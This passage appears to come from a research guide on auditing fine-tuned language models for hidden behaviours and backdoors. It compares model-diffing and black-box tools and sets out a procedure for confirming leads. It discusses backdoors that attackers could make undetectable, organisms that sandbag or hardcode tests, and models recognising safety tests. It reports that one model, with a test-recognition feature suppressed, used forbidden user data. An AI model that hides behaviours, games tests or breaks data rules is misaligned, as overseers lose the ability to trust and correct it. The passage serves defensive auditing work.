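Testing more ordinary prompts gives little evidence about whether a trigger exists, because a model could show the behaviour on none of them and still show it every time the trigger appears.

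The value of a clean result depends on how often the test catches the behaviour in question. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(clean result | hidden behaviour) / P(clean result | no hidden behaviour).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a fully fine-tuned model contains a redirect to ".invalid". The one-page review missed 7 of 47 such models and passed 313 of 320 ordinary ones, so a clean review lowers the chance to about 1.7%. Starting from the same 10%, a clean review lowers the chance of an extra web request only to about 6%, because the review missed it in 9 of 15 models. The chance of a one-character change stays at about 10%, because the review missed it all 12 times.

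Clean results from several methods are stronger evidence than a clean result from one, especially if some methods examine the weights and others the activations or outputs. But the auditor can't simply multiply the methods' miss rates, because a backdoor that escapes one method may be more likely to escape the others. Those rates also come mostly from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to avoid detection. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor undetectable, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. An auditor who reports a clean result should therefore say which kinds of hidden behaviour the tests can find and how often they find them.

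## Checking whether a finding is real

Miss rates like these, and most of the success rates reported for reading activations, weights and outputs, come from model organisms. If organisms are easier to audit than the models auditors will meet in practice, these figures are too optimistic. Results from perplexity differencing give some reason to suspect this. Most organisms revealed their trained behaviour after random openings, but the method's developers doubt that a capable, deceptive model would. Tests on organisms also provide little evidence about false alarms, because nearly every model in them has something to find.

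### Diluting the training data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests how much its results depend on narrow training data. The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on 40,000 synthetic documents containing false facts, then repeated the training with ordinary web text mixed in. They also measured how well each model learned the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task where the model judged which was more likely, the true account or the false one.

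Adding one passage of web text for every ten documents substantially weakened the traces. In Llama, they fell to the level of an untrained model. Llama also learned the false facts less well, so its traces may have weakened partly because there was less to detect. Qwen and Gemma lost their traces more gradually and kept more of the false facts. Once the training data contained equal amounts of web text and documents, the AI agent that reads the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting, meaning it could name the general subject at best.

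Diff Mining holds up better under dilution, and so does ADL on another kind of organism. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data of organisms that give bad advice weakened the traces, but the ADL agent still scored higher than a black-box agent with 50 prompts, and the models remained misaligned. Full fine-tuning doesn't hide the traces either. For the false facts, it left slightly stronger traces than LoRA did.

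### Broad training and late narrow training

The researchers used ADL to compare the base and chat versions of three models. In general, neither the token lists nor the steered answers revealed more about ordinary chat training than their baselines did. The one exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", at a single token position in Qwen3 1.7B. Without access to the training data, the researchers could not tell whether these phrases were related to it.

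They also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that handles images and text, each trained to answer questions about biomedical, food or satellite images. This training is broader than a model organism's but narrower than chat training, and it left faint traces. The ADL agent could still describe the training in some cases, and it did better without sending any prompts than the black-box agent did with 50. It did worse when allowed to send five prompts. It often started with the right hypothesis, then abandoned it after describing imaginary images to both the original and fine-tuned models and getting similar replies.

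The trace of a narrow fine-tune can still be visible when the comparison also includes a much broader change. The researchers saw this when they compared models trained on false facts with the base model, so that the difference also included all of chat training. An auditor who has only the base model might therefore be able to detect a narrow fine-tune that a contractor added at the end of training. However, the researchers conclude that a signal stronger than that of all chat training is artificially strong, and that realistic post-training on varied data would leave a much weaker one.

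ADL is a reasonable test for what a late, narrow stage of training installed, but a very weak one for a loyalty that a developer has spread through months of broad post-training.

### Comparing tools on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool configurations by giving each one to an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every configuration, the agent could hold ordinary conversations with the model under audit. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours the model might have, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each configuration.

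Three of the tools change how the agent samples text. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion drops the chat template. In the "scaffolded" version of each, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent gets all the results at once. The table also includes the later result for perplexity differencing.

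| Tool given to the agent | Average success | Needs the earlier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | No |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | No |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% | No |
| Conversation only | 35.5% | No |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | No |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | No |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | No |
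| Perplexity differencing | 73% | Not necessarily; an unrelated model can replace it |

The original 13 configurations also included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the Logit Lens. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that tools that read a model's internals do worse than the best black-box tools. But none of the 13 compares the fine-tuned model with its earlier version, so this result doesn't show how well model diffing works. The autoencoders and oracles depend on the earlier model only for their training.

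Perplexity differencing compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model, and it nearly always succeeds on the model organisms trained on documents. The reference can be an unrelated model, whereas ADL, Diff Mining, single-architecture crosscoders and rank truncation of the weight change all need the earlier model or a close reconstruction of it. The introspection adapter needs many other fine-tunes of the earlier model to train on. The adapter's success rate comes from a separate comparison, so it shouldn't be ranked against the other methods' rates.

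#### Why some organisms are easier

How an organism was trained affects the agent's success rate as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on organisms that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained not to confess with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It succeeded in only 22.2% of attempts on organisms that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then been trained not to confess with KTO, a stronger method. On this harder group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with conversation alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

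Training on documents puts the behaviour into words and also makes a model organism vulnerable to text completion. A model trained on 40,000 reports about PRISM-4's odd habits may write another one when the chat template is missing. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with the SFT group and 82.6% with the KTO group.

Dilution may be another reason. Half of the demonstration data is ordinary conversation, the same proportion at which the ADL agent failed on false facts. Nobody has tested this explanation on AuditBench, but mixing ordinary text into the documents would be one way to do it.

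#### Useful evidence that the agent doesn't use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the evidence separately, they gave a tool's raw output to a model and asked for ten guesses at the behaviour. They also asked a judge that already knew the behaviour whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Tools that did well on these tests didn't always improve the agent's success rate.

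The agent sometimes doesn't use the tool it is given. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distract it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those false admissions. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with conversation alone. But it found the animal-welfare model in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. In runs where it read the summaries, the agent sent about a third as many prompts of its own.

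The agent may also see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding.

The same gap probably affects other results where researchers matched evidence to a behaviour they already knew about, such as Diff Mining's list of reward-model biases.

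AuditBench also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Every organism has a hidden behaviour, and the agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Kocher and colleagues mention a harder game that included harmless models. Of its five models, two were deliberately underperforming in tests and three were decoys. The auditors had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests, but they classified only one of the five correctly.

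### Real differences, but not the intended one

An agent that compares two models can also find a difference that is real but irrelevant. A team at Google DeepMind built an agent that sends the same prompts to two models and looks for consistent differences. It has up to ten turns and can request five samples at a time. The team instructed it to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to state exactly when a difference occurs. They ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

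They first tested the agent on cases where they knew the answer. When it compared two identical copies of a model, it rarely reported a difference. They then gave one copy a hidden instruction that applied only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent often identified both the behaviour and its trigger. In one run, it reported that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. For subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could see only one of the models.

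By contrast, the agent found several differences between the original Gemma 2 9B and the version trained to assume that the user is a woman, and the ones the team checked seemed to be real. The trained model gave shorter answers with less formatting, was less likely to point out that it was an AI when discussing safety, and answered logic puzzles without showing its work. But the agent did not report the assumption about gender in any of the 50 runs.

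The team thinks the organism is at fault because training damaged the model in several ways that are more noticeable than the intended behaviour, and that an agent looking for differences will naturally report this damage instead. The text comparisons by Kempf and colleagues support them, since the model rarely showed the assumption even on prompts that gave it a chance to appear, which left an agent little to find.

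That explains the miss, but the miss still counts against the method, because a real fine-tune will have side effects too and an auditor can't replace it with a cleaner one. This agent could also choose its own prompts, and the right questions do bring out the behaviour.

The saved conversations could show which explanation is right. If the assumption appears in them, the agent missed it. If it doesn't, the next step is to give both models more prompts about clothes, family and relationships. If these reveal the assumption, the agent chose the wrong prompts. If even these rarely reveal it, the model organism is a poor test. Auditors can guard against such misses by continuing to search after they find the first real difference, since the most obvious one may be a side effect.

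### Comparisons of production models

The Google DeepMind team also ran its agent on pairs of released Gemini models. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's gender and name. When refusing requests about weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline even if the prompt hadn't mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro added one only if it had. Another model selected these as among the most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair, so they show what the agent can find but not how reliable a typical finding is.

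Perplexity differencing found a political change in a released model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In a comparison with its base model, many of the top completions were written from the perspective of Chinese law, regulation or official policy. The other Qwen models tested didn't show the same pattern. ADL failed on chat training, but this result shows that some effects of broad post-training are visible in what a model writes.

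The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) gives the most detailed example from a developer. Anthropic compared the model's internal features at different stages of training, using "honeypot" prompts designed to elicit misbehaviour. Several features linked to recognising a test became more active during training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model's behaviour on safety tests may therefore have improved partly because it had learned to recognise them.

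Anthropic then suppressed the feature and repeated its automated audits, and misbehaviour became more common. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter under competitive pressure and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it refused, but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. However, none of these experiments made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse overall than the older Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so recognising tests can't explain all of its improvement.

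In a third check, Anthropic tested whether the features matter when nobody manipulates them. It had an earlier snapshot of the model answer each of 100 honeypot prompts ten times. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted good or bad behaviour better than chance, but only weakly, so recognising tests seems to account for a small part of the variation between answers. Anthropic notes that the effect needn't involve strategic deception, since a suspicious scenario might just remind the model of its principles.

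Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5 system card* (2026) reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to say it is being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### A procedure for confirming a lead

Anthropic used three checks to get from a change in some features to a claim about behaviour. An auditor who has a list of tokens, a feature or a strange completion can use similar checks.

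1. **State a testable prediction.** Write down what the fine-tuned model will do, on which prompts, how much more often than the comparison model, and what result would count against the claim. "The model is biased about medicine" is too vague. "It advises against vaccination in more answers to parents' questions than the comparison model does" is testable. Do this before collecting the data that will test it.

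2. **Query both models on fresh prompts.** Don't reuse prompts that produced the lead. Include some that fall just outside the predicted condition, because agents often get the condition wrong. A separate person or agent should run this test, which the Google DeepMind team expects would substantially reduce false positives. The judge shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and a second judge should check a sample. In the ADL study, three judge models agreed only moderately about which tokens were relevant (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though they agreed better when grading the agent's conclusions (0.81).

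3. **Compare with a benign fine-tune of the same earlier model.** Train it by the same method, on a similar amount of data about the same subject, but without the suspected behaviour. This separates the behaviour from the effects of studying the subject, which is why Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models. With one answer to each of n prompts, the difference between the rates p_ft and p_benign has a standard error of

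   SE = √[(p_ft(1 − p_ft) + p_benign(1 − p_benign)) / n],

   and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 SE on each side. If there are several answers to each prompt, average them first and calculate the error from those averages, since answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

4. **Intervene on the suspected feature.** Suppress it in the fine-tuned model and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer, then do the same with a control direction of similar size. Check that the answers are still coherent. If nothing changes, the behaviour may still be real, but the auditor has no evidence that this feature causes it.

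5. **Report false positives.** Run the whole search on several benign fine-tunes and on two copies of the same model. Count how many leads pass the same tests, and say how many leads the auditor tested on the suspect. At a 5% error rate, 20 false leads will produce one false confirmation on average.

#### An invented example

In this invented example, a chain of hardware shops fine-tunes a public chat model to advise its customers. Diff Mining lists "tile", "grout", "sealant" and "Falcon", the name of a bathroom sealant, among the tokens that fine-tuning boosted most. The auditor suspects that someone trained the model to promote Falcon.

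The first prediction is that the model recommends Falcon for ordinary bathroom jobs more often than a benign fine-tune does. To make the benign fine-tune, the auditor trains the original chat model on the chain's catalogue, which covers three bathroom sealants without favouring any of them. Each model then answers 200 new questions.

While reading the answers, the auditor notices that the chain's model once recommended Falcon for sealing a drinking-water tank, although Falcon is labelled unsafe for that use. The auditor then predicts that the model recommends Falcon for unsuitable jobs more often than the benign version does, and tests this second prediction on another 200 questions, leaving out the one about the tank.

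| Model | Recommends Falcon for ordinary jobs | Recommends Falcon for unsuitable jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2% | 1% |
| Benign fine-tune | 38% | 3% |
| The chain's model | 41% | 24% |

The benign fine-tune shows that the first prediction has little support, although both predictions would seem correct to an auditor who looked only at the original model. The difference for the first prediction is 3 percentage points (95% interval −7 to 13), so the model probably recommends Falcon for ordinary jobs mainly because it has learned what the chain sells. The difference for the second is 21 points (95% interval 15 to 27), which is far too large to be chance.

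Next, the auditor uses separate prompts about unsuitable jobs to find the direction of the average activation difference between the chain's model and the benign one. Replacing the values along this direction with the original model's lowers the rate of unsuitable recommendations from 24% to 9%. Doing the same along a control direction lowers it only to 23%. The first direction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

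Finally, the auditor runs the same search on ten benign fine-tunes. Two of the 40 leads it produces pass the test in step 3, and the larger of their differences is 7 points. At that rate, the six leads from the chain's model would yield about 0.3 false positives. That one of the six passed would be weak evidence on its own, but its difference is three times the 7 points, which is much stronger evidence.

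The auditor can now report that the chain's model recommends Falcon for unsuitable jobs about 21 percentage points more often than a benign fine-tune does, on questions like those tested. The auditor has not proven that someone planted this behaviour, because careless answers in the training data could also have caused it.
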